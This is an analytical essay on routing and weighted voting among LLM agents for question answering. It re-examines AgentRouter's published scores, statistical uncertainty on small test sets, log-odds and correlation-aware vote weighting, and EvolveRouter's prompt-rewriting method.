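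The argument for a pool of 24 agents is that both the backbone and the strategy matter. Zhang and colleagues publish the scores of all 24, so a reader can check how much each contributes. The table below gives the average F1 of each backbone over its six strategies, with the lowest and highest in brackets:

| Backbone | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.1 (70.5–74.9) | 67.8 (66.4–68.7) | 60.6 (59.4–61.8) | 41.6 (39.1–44.9) |
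| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 (40.9–44.7) | 57.6 (55.9–59.7) | 59.9 (58.9–60.4) | 34.8 (31.7–39.0) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45.7 (43.7–47.7) | 57.5 (53.5–58.8) | 54.9 (53.8–56.1) | 56.7 (48.2–59.3) |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.5 (40.9–48.2) | 55.1 (52.3–56.5) | 56.5 (55.2–58.3) | 47.3 (45.7–49.6) |

On 2Wiki, gpt-oss-20b scores above 70 with every strategy, and no other backbone reaches 50 with any. Choosing the wrong backbone lowers the score by more than 20 points, compared with a few points for the wrong strategy.

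The share of the spread that comes from the backbone can be calculated. Let m be the mean of the 24 scores, m_b the mean of the six agents with backbone b, and s_a the score of agent a. Then

backbone's share = 6 · Σ_b (m_b − m)² / Σ_a (s_a − m)²

This share is 98% on 2Wiki (3,497/3,585), 93% on HotpotQA, 89% on NewsQA and 90% on TriviaQA. By the same calculation, the six strategies account for 1% to 4%. The remaining 1% to 9% comes from particular pairings and from noise.

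Strategy makes a large difference for Mixtral on TriviaQA, where it scores 48.2 with the raw strategy and 8 to 11 points more with any other. Elsewhere, the ranking of strategies changes from one dataset to another. Multi-agent summary is gpt-oss-20b's best strategy on 2Wiki and its worst on HotpotQA. Self-consistency has the lowest average of the six strategies on 2Wiki and the highest on TriviaQA.

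In Zhang and colleagues' table, Llama's scores on NewsQA range only from 55.2 to 58.3 across strategies, with standard deviations of about 2 at both ends. The strategies therefore overlap, although the researchers describe the performance of agents with the same backbone as widely spread and non-overlapping.

These averages don't show whether strategy matters on individual questions. Two strategies could both average 70 but be right on different questions, and a router could then gain by picking the right strategy for each question. A direct test would be to train one router on only the six gpt-oss-20b agents and another on only the four raw agents, and compare both with the router trained on the full pool. Zhang and colleagues report neither test, so it is possible that on 2Wiki the router learned little more than to favor gpt-oss-20b, which a developer could learn from the training averages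 without building a graph.

The individual agents' EM scores need more caution than their F1 scores. On HotpotQA, the raw agents of the four backbones score 46.83, 50.83, 44.83 and 43.83, all ending in .83. The chain-of-thought agents score 46.20, 56.20, 44.20 and 42.20, all ending in .20. Each of the other four strategies also has the same decimals across backbones. The 24 standard deviations, when sorted, rise from 0.28 to 1.66 in equal steps of 0.06. An average over three runs of 100 questions must end in .00, .33 or .67, as the router's EM scores do, so endings of .83 and .20 should not occur. Separate measurements would not produce such patterns, and the paper describes no adjustment that would explain them.

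The gaps between backbones are probably real, because they are large and Huang and colleagues also found gpt-oss-20b far ahead on 2Wiki when they measured the pool in 2026. But the best single agent's EM and AgentRouter's EM leads over that agent both come from the doubtful table.

### Fewer votes

Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the full vote with a vote of the 3, 5 or 10 agents with the highest weights on each question (F1, then EM):

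| Agents kept | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.4 / 68.3 | 68.4 / 55.3 | 68.2 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 49.7 |
| 5 | 77.0 / 70.7 | 69.2 / 56.3 | 68.1 / 51.7 | 59.1 / 47.7 |
| 10 | 76.4 / 70.7 | 70.1 / 56.7 | 66.5 / 50.0 | 62.7 / 50.7 |
| 24 | 74.9 / 67.3 | 70.5 / 57.3 | 65.6 / 48.7 | 63.4 / 51.0 |

On 2Wiki, a vote of five agents (K = 5) reaches an F1 of 77.02, which is 2.1 points above the best single agent. Limiting the vote to five likely helps because 18 of the 24 agents are weak on this dataset and their small weights add up. For example, the six gpt-oss-20b agents might have a weight of 0.10 each, with the other 18 sharing the remaining 0.40. If the gpt-oss-20b agents split three against three, each side has 0.30 and the weak agents decide the result. A third answer wins if it gets more than 0.30 of their weight. With K = 5, only gpt-oss-20b agents vote,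 so the weak agents can't affect the result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a smaller vote helps on multi-hop questions and that more agents help on direct ones. This fits 2Wiki and TriviaQA, but not HotpotQA, a multi-hop dataset where the full vote is best, or NewsQA, a direct one where a vote of three is best. The strength of the weaker agents may matter more than the type of question. On HotpotQA, the other three backbones are about 10 points behind gpt-oss-20b rather than almost 30, so their votes carry more information. This doesn't explain NewsQA, where the backbones are even closer.

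A developer using these results would have to choose K. Picking the best row in the table for each dataset would overstate the method's performance, because the scores come from the test questions. If the four settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 2 points, the highest score would on average be about 2.1 points too high. The real inflation would be smaller, because the four settings use the same questions and many of the same answers, so their errors partly cancel. Still, the gain from K = 5 on 2Wiki is only 2.2 points.

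When all four datasets use the same K, their mean F1 is 68.0 for K = 3, 68.4 for K = 5, 68.9 for K = 10 and 68.6 for K = 24. Picking the best K for each dataset after seeing the results raises the mean to 69.8. A fair test would choose K on the 100 validation questions and report only the test score for that K.

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling temperatures between 0.3 and 0.6 gave the best scores on HotpotQA and NewsQA, but they list a temperature of 0.2 for their model calls, so they did not tune every setting to its best result.

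### Moving a router to another dataset

Zhang and colleagues also trained routers on one dataset and tested them on another. They measured the loss as a percentage of what a router trained on the target dataset scored with the same K:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 loss, K = 3 | F1 loss, K = 24 | F1 that remains, K = 24 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki | HotpotQA | 0.0% | 2.0% | 69.1 | 63.3 |
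| 2Wiki | TriviaQA | 11.7% | 11.9% | 55.8 | 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2Wiki | 35.0% | 29.4% | 52.8 | 70.1 |
| TriviaQA | NewsQA | 17.5% | 6.1% | 61.6 | 59.1 |

The router trained on TriviaQA loses 29% to 38% of its F1 on 2Wiki, depending on K. With all 24 agents it scores 52.8, about the same as the average agent and 17 points below a plain majority vote, so a user would do much better without the router. The router trained on 2Wiki loses about 12% to 15% on TriviaQA and at most 2% on HotpotQA, where it still slightly beats the best single agent.

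The paper's explanation is that skills learned for multi-hop reasoning help with factual questions, but not the reverse. But the same 24 agents answer the questions in every case, and the router learns only which of them to trust. The table of backbones suggests a simpler explanation. The best backbone is gpt-oss-20b on both 2Wiki and HotpotQA, so a router that had learned only to trust gpt-oss-20b would also transfer well between them. On TriviaQA the best is Mixtral, which has an average F1 of only 45.7 on 2Wiki. With K = 3, the TriviaQA router's score on 2Wiki works out at 49.0, close to the 47.7 of Mixtral's best agent.

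The 2Wiki router's vote of three scores 52.9 on TriviaQA. If the router chose only gpt-oss-20b there, the vote should score around 45, the level of the best gpt-oss-20b agent. The weights must therefore shift towards other backbones on at least some trivia questions, which suggests that the router responds to the question or its passages.

A router needs training questions like the ones it will route. This lesson is better supported than the explanation, because the router trained on TriviaQA lost 22 points of F1 on 2Wiki even with all 24 agents, a drop too large to be chance. However, the paper tests only four of the twelve possible pairs of training and test sets, and none of the four uses HotpotQA or NewsQA for training.

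### How much 100 questions can show

Most of the differences discussed so far are between one and five points, and each dataset has 100 test questions. If these are a random sample of questions of the same kind, their average will differ from the average over an unlimited supply by some amount of luck. The *standard error* is the typical size of that difference. When every answer scores 0 or 1, as with EM, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

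SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For AgentRouter on 2Wiki, p = 0.673 and n = 100, so SE = √(0.673 × 0.327 / 100) ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 58 to 77. F1 varies less, because it gives partial credit, but the same formula sets an upper limit of 4.3 points for the router's F1 of 74.86.

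Zhang and colleagues report the router's EM as 67.33 ± 0.54, which makes the score look more precise than it is. The 0.54 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same 100 questions. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary on given questions, but not how much the score would change with a different set of questions. The total variance is the sum of these two variances.

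Most of the uncertainty here comes from the choice of questions. A standard deviation of 0.0054 between runs corresponds to a variance of 100 × 0.0054² ≈ 0.003 per question, while the total variance per question is 0.673 × 0.327 ≈ 0.22. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for only about 1% of the total, and averaging three runs leaves the standard error almost unchanged.

The best single agent on 2Wiki has an EM of 63.75, with a standard error of 4.8 points. AgentRouter leads it by 3.6 points. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is √(4.7² + 4.8²) ≈ 6.7 points, so the lead could easily be chance.

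Treating them as separate wastes information, because both methods answered the same questions. An unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the difference much the same. A *paired comparison* uses this by taking the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Under EM, every question that both methods get right or both get wrong contributes a difference of 0, and only the disagreements matter. Suppose the router has a lead of four questions out of 100:

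| Only the router is right | Only the agent is right | Standard error of the lead | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 points | 13% |
| 6 | 2 | 2.8 points | 29% |
| 12 | 8 | 4.5 points | 50% |

The last column comes from a sign test and gives the probability that fair coin tosses would divide the disagreements at least this unevenly, in either direction. Even if the only disagreements are four that all favour the router, equally good methods would split them this unevenly 13% of the time. A lead of four on 100 questions therefore cannot pass the usual 5% threshold. A lead of six can, but only if the agent is never right where the router is wrong.

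Pairing would therefore sharpen the comparison but might not make the lead convincing. In many of the language model comparisons Wang studied, the paired standard error was about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which would be 4.7 points here. A router probably agrees with a strong agent in its own pool more often than two unrelated models agree, so the paired standard error here could be lower. Zhang and colleagues could calculate it without any new model calls, because they stored the agents' answers. The Python library *evalci* (2026) computes intervals and significance tests from a table of per-question scores.

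The four datasets together give better evidence than any one of them. AgentRouter's average F1 is 2.1 points higher than that of the best single agent. If the paired standard error on each dataset were 3 points, the standard error of the average would be 3/√4 = 1.5 points, so the lead would be 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. The comparison does favour the single agent, because the best one was identified with hindsight. AgentRouter's average lead over the majority vote is 7.9 points, which would be about four standard errors even if the standard error on each dataset were 4 points. There is therefore good evidence that learned weights beat equal weights, but much weaker evidence that they beat a well-chosen single agent.

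The 100 NewsQA test questions may provide less information than 100 independent questions would. If the NewsQA file groups questions by article, at about 12 each, the test questions cover only eight or nine articles, and questions about the same article tend to be similarly difficult. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. AgentRouter and GraphRouter both have their largest EM leads over the pool on NewsQA, and those results could depend on just a few articles.

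A larger test is feasible. If the router and the best agent disagree on 8% of questions, the test would need about 770 questions for the 95% interval around a measured lead of 2 points to exclude zero. At 68 model calls per question for the answers and the graph, it would take about 52,000 calls, compared with 40,800 for training and validating the router.

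## How much each vote should count

AgentRouter's learned weights clearly beat equal votes, but their lead over the best single agent is uncertain. This may be because the weights are not the best for voting. Probability theory gives the exact best weights when the developer knows how often each agent is right, the agents err independently, and each question has two possible answers.

### The log-odds rule

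Suppose that the answers A and B are equally likely before anyone votes, and that agent i is right with probability p_i. Independence means that, once the correct answer is fixed, one agent's vote says nothing about another's. If A is correct, each agent voting for A did so with probability p_i, and each agent voting for B did so with probability 1 − p_i. If B is correct, these probabilities swap. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of A against B after the vote are the odds before it (here 1) times the ratio of the two probabilities of seeing these votes:

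P(A | votes) / P(B | votes) = ∏ p_i/(1 − p_i) over the A voters ÷ ∏ p_i/(1 − p_i) over the B voters

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so A is the likelier answer exactly when its voters have the larger total of

w_i = log( p_i / (1 − p_i) )

This number is the agent's *log-odds*. Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the votes is right more often. An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other answer.

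*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derived the rule for groups of people with a common goal, such as a firm's department heads. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) derived it independently and traced the same mathematics to earlier work on pattern recognition and automata.

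If one agent is right 80% of the time and three others are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%. When all three agree, their odds of being right rise to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1, or 77%. This is still below 80%, so the rule follows the first agent even against all three. The first agent's weight, log 4 ≈ 1.39, is greater than the combined weight of the other three, 3 × log 1.5 ≈ 1.22.

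A fourth 60% agent raises the weak agents' total to 1.62, so the four together can overrule the strong one. The rule is then wrong only if the strong agent is wrong and at least one weak agent sides with it, or if it is right and all four oppose it. Its accuracy is

0.8 × (1 − 0.4⁴) + 0.2 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 80.5%

Adding four agents to the strong one therefore raises accuracy by half a percentage point. With equal votes, the five agents would be right only 75.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to run the strong agent alone.

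The gain is larger when no single agent dominates. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One strong voter alone scores 90.0%, a simple majority 87.7% and the log-odds vote 92.7%. Scaled to add up to 1, the log-odds weights are 0.392 for each strong voter and 0.072 for each weak one, but weights of 1/3 and 1/9 lead to the same decision every time. The strong voters win if they agree, and the majority of the weak ones decides if they don't. A router can therefore get the size of its weights quite wrong and still vote optimally, as long as the same groups of agents win as with the exact weights.

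### More than two possible answers

Most of AgentRouter's questions have many possible answers. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to K options. They shuffle the options so that an agent's wrong votes fall evenly on the K − 1 wrong labels. Each wrong label then gets the agent's vote with probability (1 − p_i)/(K − 1), and the best weight becomes

w_i = log( (K − 1) · p_i / (1 − p_i) )

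This is the old weight plus log(K − 1). Every supporter adds the same bonus, so an answer gains from having more supporters, even weak ones. With two options, it took four 60% agents to overrule the 80% agent. With three options, two are enough, because their odds are 3 × 3 = 9 against the strong agent's 8. Fewer are needed because two mistaken agents are less likely to pick the same wrong answer when there are more wrong answers. The weight is now 0 at an accuracy of 1/K, so the vote of an agent that is right 30% of the time should count against its own answer on a yes-or-no question but is useful evidence for it when there are ten options.

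Ai and colleagues simulated four independent agents with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. With two options, a plain majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, less often than the best agent alone, and the best weights raised this to 91.4%. With ten options, the majority vote reached 95.5% and the best weights 96.8%. Good weights matter less with ten options because agreement between agents is already strong evidence for an answer.

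Free-text questions have no fixed K, and Ai and colleagues leave the best weights for them as an open problem. Mistakes concentrate on a few answers. On the Falcon question, an agent that gets the name wrong will usually say "George Sanders", so K is effectively closer to two than to thousands. Counting every possible phrase would make K enormous and overstate the evidence from agreement, treating any match as almost conclusive.

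### How softmax weights differ

Suppose that a router knows each agent's accuracy and puts it into AgentRouter's softmax formula in place of F1. In the example with one strong agent (80%) and several weak ones (60%), the result depends on the softmax temperature:

| Weights | Strong agent's weight ÷ a weak agent's | Accuracy with three weak agents | Accuracy with four weak agents |
|---|---|---|---|
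| Log-odds | 3.4 | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 7.4 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.25 | 2.2 | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 1.5 | 79.2% | 75.2% |
| Average soft target, temperature 0.25 | 1.4 | 79.2% | 75.2% |

At a softmax temperature of 0.1, the strong agent always decides. At 0.5, the vote of five agents becomes a plain majority. A temperature of about 0.16 would match the log-odds ratio of 3.4, but no single temperature matches the log-odds rule for every pair of agents. On two-answer questions, the log-odds rule gives an agent that is right 52% of the time a fifth of the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, because the weaker agent is barely better than chance. Softmax at a temperature of 0.25 gives the weaker agent 73% of the stronger one's weight. Softmax also can't give zero weight to an agent that performs at chance, or negative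 weight to one that does worse.

The last row of the table is closer to how AgentRouter trains, because a router that can't distinguish between questions learns the average of their soft targets. With four weak agents, that average is 0.26 for the strong agent and 0.18 for each weak one, so three weak agents outvote the strong agent and the fourth weak one by 0.55 to 0.45. Lowering the temperature hardly helps, because at very low temperatures the agents that are right split the whole weight equally, and the strong agent's weight is still only about 1.4 times a weak agent's. In this case, even if the router learned its target perfectly, the weighted vote would be less accurate than the best agent alone.

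This is the worst case for AgentRouter, since a router that recognises which questions suit which agents can use sharper weights. Choosing the network by its vote on the validation questions may also correct some of the error. But the finished weights only compare the agents with one another, so log-odds can't be recovered from them. A developer who wanted log-odds could train a separate output for each agent to predict the probability that the agent is right.

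### Agents that make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule also assumes independent errors, which is hard to defend for a pool with six strategies on each backbone. All six use the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, to read the same passages.

The extreme case is a set of exact copies. Three copies of a 60% agent always give the same answer, so their majority is right 60% of the time, not the 64.8% expected from three independent agents. Together they should get the weight of one agent, 0.41, but the rule gives them 1.22. With a fourth copy, their total weight of 1.62 outvotes the 80% agent whenever they disagree, and accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

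Real agents fall between copies and independent voters. A common measure of how much two agents err together is the correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. Two independent agents that are each wrong 40% of the time are both wrong on 16% of questions. If φ = 0.39, the figure is 0.16 + 0.39 × 0.24 ≈ 25%. For k agents with an average correlation of φ, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

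k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

Copies (φ = 1) are worth one vote, however many there are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On a second dataset, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

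At the same φ, six strategies would be worth about 2.0 votes and all 24 agents about 2.4. Strategies that share a backbone probably correlate more strongly, and at φ = 0.60, the highest value between any two of Kohli's models, six would be worth 1.5. Zhang and colleagues could compute the real figures from their stored answers.

Shapley and Grofman suggest treating correlated voters as blocs. In AgentRouter's pool, each backbone would be a bloc. The developer would find the best rule for combining its six answers, measure how often the combined answer is right and give the bloc one log-odds weight. Shapley and Grofman describe this as a very good approximation as long as correlations between blocs are small. AgentRouter's soft target instead scores each agent separately, so adding near-copies of a Llama agent would increase Llama's total weight without adding any evidence.

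Recent measurements suggest that even different backbones are far from independent:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when their makers and architectures differed.
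- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.
- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole pool fails at once, though 17 cases leave a wide margin of error.

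Adding more models doesn't remove this problem. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove that the error of the best possible vote on two-answer questions approaches a floor as more equally accurate, equally correlated models are added. They measure correlation on a hidden scale of difficulty, so their values are not comparable with φ. The average correlation among 12 models on medical questions was 0.55. At that level, their formula limits models that are each right 60% of the time to 63.4% accuracy, however many vote. Three independent models with the same individual accuracy would reach 64.8%.

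Choosing less similar models helps a little. On the medical questions, the correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Turkmen and colleagues built a group by repeatedly adding the model that contributed the most new information. Five models chosen this way had an error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

### Estimating accuracy without reference answers

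The log-odds rule needs each voter's accuracy, which normally takes reference answers to measure. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating error rates without them. It starts from a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses that guess to estimate each voter's error rates. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stabilize.

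Agreement between voters can reveal accuracy because independent agents can agree often only if they are often right. Two such agents on two-answer questions agree with probability a = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three agents, there are three of these equations, which is enough to solve for the three accuracies if each agent is better than chance. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 agree on 56% of questions, 1 and 3 also on 56%, and 2 and 3 on 52%. The left-hand sides are then 0.12, 0.12 and 0.04. For agent 1, 2p₁ − 1 = √(0.12 × 0.12 / 0.04) = 0.6, so it is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two.

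If agents 2 and 3 are copies, they agree on 100% of questions instead of 52%. The same equations then give the copies an accuracy of 100% and the best agent 56%, because the method counts shared errors as skill. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out more generally, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, that estimators of this kind typically assume independent errors and fail when models share them. In Kohli's panel, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

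Weights estimated without reference answers can still improve on equal ones. Ai and colleagues estimated the accuracies of four models from how often their answers agreed, and weighted their votes by the log-odds rule for K options. The weighted vote scored 90.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 89.3% for the majority vote. On two other datasets, the gains were 1.5 and 0.5 points. The best single model scored higher on MMLU, at 91.0%, but identifying it requires reference answers.

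An older shortcut is to count how often a voter agrees with the majority. Shapley and Grofman report that, under reasonable assumptions, this is a good stand-in for the voter's log-odds. It could mislead on 2Wiki, where the weaker backbones hold most of the votes in AgentRouter's pool. When their agents share a mistake, the better backbone's agents score lower for answering correctly.

### Weights from a model's agreement with itself

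All of these methods give an agent one weight for a whole dataset. A model's consistency across several sampled answers to a question can supply a weight for that question without any training.

ModelSwitch, which Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, divides a fixed number of samples equally among several models, ordered from strongest to weakest. If all of a model's samples agree, the system returns their answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next model. When it reaches the last model, it samples that model and takes a weighted vote over all the answers collected. Each sample's vote is the product of an internal and an external weight. The internal weight is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and falls as its answers become more scattered, as measured by their entropy. The external weight reflects the model's past performance.

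Suppose three models each give five answers. The first answers A three times and B twice, the second answers B three times and A twice, and the third answers C five times. A, B and C each get five votes in a plain count. If the formula divides entropy by its largest possible value for five samples, the first two models get an internal weight of about 0.67 and the third gets 1. C then wins with 5 votes to 3.3 each for A and B.

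The evidence for this design comes from six models, each sampled 16 times per question. On two sets of mathematics questions, more scattered answers went with more errors, with correlations from 0.6 to 1.0. ModelSwitch scored 79.7% on MathBench with up to 16 samples shared between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, while self-consistency with 16 samples scored 75.3% with Gemini alone and 72.7% with GPT-4o mini alone. Because it can stop early, ModelSwitch used 34% fewer samples on average over six datasets. It scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with Claude 3 Haiku as a third model and a budget of 15 samples. Six debate and discussion systems with the same budget scored between 44% and 52.6%. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may show a different relationship between consistency and accuracy.

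*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses consistency to pick one model rather than to weight a vote. It samples each small model three times, takes the model's most common answer and uses that answer's share of the samples as a confidence score. The model with the highest score supplies the final answer, and ties go to the model with the best accuracy on validation questions. With three samples, the score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so ties must be common. Both systems rely partly on reference answers, which SLM-MUX uses to break ties and ModelSwitch uses to order the models and set the external weights.

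Wang and colleagues tested SLM-MUX with Llama 3.1 8B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B (accuracy in %):

| Method | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, one sample | 56.8 | 38.9 | 84.2 |
| Best single model, self-consistency | 58.0 | 42.4 | 86.8 |
| Debate between the models | 51.6 | 36.8 | 80.8 |
| SLM-MUX | 61.8 | 42.1 | 87.8 |

MATH contains competition problems, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K contains school word problems. Self-consistency is the fair baseline for SLM-MUX because it also samples repeatedly. SLM-MUX scores 3.8 points higher than self-consistency on MATH and 1.0 higher on GSM8K, but 0.3 lower on GPQA. The standard errors are as large as 3.5 points, and only the MATH gain exceeds that.

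The choice of models made a larger difference. Wang and colleagues searched five models for combinations that could together answer many questions, and penalised combinations in which one model was consistently wrong while another was right. The best pair for each dataset beat its stronger member by 4.3 to 4.5 points. Adding models raised the share of questions that at least one model answered correctly, but on GPQA the system's accuracy peaked at two models and then fell.

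The penalty exists because neither system can distinguish a consistently right model from a consistently wrong one. AgentRouter's pool could supply a similar signal without generating more answers, since each backbone model already gives six per question. But if a model wrongly identifies George Sanders as the Falcon under every strategy, its six answers will all agree and it will get the highest possible confidence.

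## EvolveRouter: rewriting weak prompts and stopping once answers agree

AgentRouter's pool of agents is fixed, so if an agent keeps failing because of a badly worded prompt, the router can only learn to give it less weight. EvolveRouter (Huang et al., April 2026) starts from AgentRouter's 24 agents. It also rewrites prompts, and it asks agents one at a time until enough of them agree.

### Choosing which prompts to rewrite

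Training begins as in AgentRouter. The system runs all 24 agents on 500 questions, turns their F1 scores into soft targets and trains the graph network. It then records which questions each agent failed and how much weight the router gave the agent on average. These records determine a priority for each agent:

priority(a) = (1 − F1_a) × (α + w_a)

Here F1_a is the agent's mean F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, w_a is its average weight, and α is a constant that Huang and colleagues set to 0.3.

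Suppose agent A has a mean F1 of 0.55 and an average weight of 0.10, while agent B has an F1 of 0.45 and a weight of 0.01. A's priority is 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.180 and B's is 0.55 × 0.31 = 0.171, so the system rewrites A's prompt first even though B is the worse agent. Improving B would change little because its vote almost never decides a question, whereas A's mistakes enter the vote with ten times the weight.

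The constant α makes this preference weak. The average weight in a pool of 24 is 0.042, so the second factor is between 0.30 and about 0.40 for nearly every agent. If B's F1 were 0.40 instead of 0.45, its priority would be 0.186 and B would go first. Without α, A's priority would be eight times B's.

On 2Wiki, the formula probably selects mostly agents with little router weight for rewriting. Llama with debate has an F1 of 44.5, so its priority is at least 0.555 × 0.3 ≈ 0.167 even at zero weight. The raw gpt-oss-20b agent, with an F1 of 71.8, would need an average weight of about 0.29, seven times an equal share, to match that. These F1 scores are from the test set, but scores on the training questions are unlikely to differ enough to change the order. Rewriting also helped less on 2Wiki than on any other dataset.

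Before ranking the agents, the system keeps only strategies that underperform with at least three of the four backbones, since poor results with only one or two are more likely to come from the model than from the prompt. If no strategy qualifies, the system lowers the threshold to two or one.

Huang and colleagues also tried always rewriting the agent with the lowest F1. This scored below their method on all five datasets, and on TriviaQA its F1 was 59.5, compared with 62.8 without any rewriting. They credit the router's weights for their method's advantage, but the method also rewrites up to three agents per round and filters the strategies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Ranking agents by 1 − F1 alone, with everything else unchanged, would test that effect directly.

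### Writing and testing a new prompt

For each chosen agent, GPT-4o mini receives the current prompt, examples of failed questions and a summary of the errors. It writes three candidate prompts, each at a different sampling temperature. It may add one to three sentences, rephrase existing ones or delete unhelpful ones, but it must keep the agent's strategy and output format.

In one published case, the question was what a football statistics body voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. The system answered "Peter Schmeichel", the father's name, instead of the reference answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper". The rewritten chain-of-thought prompt told the model to trace each entity in the question through the passages and to check that its answer addressed the question. The system then answered correctly. In another case, the system had answered "yes" when the reference answer was "Henry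 J. Kaiser". The rewritten self-consistency prompt asked for the full and exact answer, which EM and F1 also reward.

The system tests each candidate on questions that the agent had failed, together with some other validation questions. A candidate passes if it meets three conditions:

- its mean F1 is not below the old prompt's by more than a small tolerance;
- at least one question improves;
- if the mean does fall, no more questions get worse than get better.

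A prompt can therefore pass with a slightly lower mean if it helps at least as many questions as it harms. Huang and colleagues also give a stricter version that doesn't let the mean fall, but they say their code uses the looser one. Both tests are easier to pass than they look, because an agent that scored 0 on a question can't do worse on it, so even random changes in its answers can raise but not lower the mean on its past failures. The other validation questions guard against this only if there are enough of them.

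After accepting new prompts, the system reruns the changed agents on the training questions and recomputes the soft targets. All 24 targets can change, because each agent's share depends on how the others performed. The router then continues training from its previous state. Each round changes only two or three agents and reuses the stored answers of the rest, so it takes roughly a tenth of the work of collecting the first set of answers. If the router's F1 on the validation questions falls by more than 0.03, the system restores the previous version. An agent whose rewrites fail three times in a row keeps its prompt permanently. Gains usually level off after two or three rounds.

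Huang and colleagues also retrained the router from scratch after the rewrites, and its F1 was 0.8 to 5.2 points lower than with continued training. They argue that a new router has to learn again what the old one knew about the 21 or 22 unchanged agents. The continued router may also have had more training in total.

Later systems take this combination further. *EEVEE* (2026) alternates between improving the router and improving the prompts, keeping the other fixed each time. It examines questions on which the chosen prompt failed and another succeeded, whereas EvolveRouter's priority formula counts all failures equally, including those on questions no agent could answer. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) searches for prompts and model assignments together and includes cost in the search, but EvolveRouter never changes an agent's backbone.

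### Why the weights don't show how many agents to ask

Huang and colleagues remark that the router's weights rank agents reliably but give little indication of how many to ask. This is because the soft target is 0.042 for every agent both when all 24 are right and when all 24 are wrong, although one agent is enough in the first case and no number is enough in the second.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between order and scale in the confidence that agents report in their own answers. The study tested gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the model in AgentRouter's pool, on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the agents reported an average confidence of 79% and were right only 52% of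 the time. Rescaling the confidence scores against known answers reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.278 to 0.008 and left the order of the scores almost unchanged.

Confidence scores can also rank answers in the wrong order. In tests of Google's Gemma 4 31B on mathematics and biology, the right answer had the higher confidence only 54% of the time in one subject and 44% in the other. Picking the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than picking one at random. EvolveRouter's weights come from measured F1 scores rather than self-reports, so their order should be more reliable, at least on questions like those in training.

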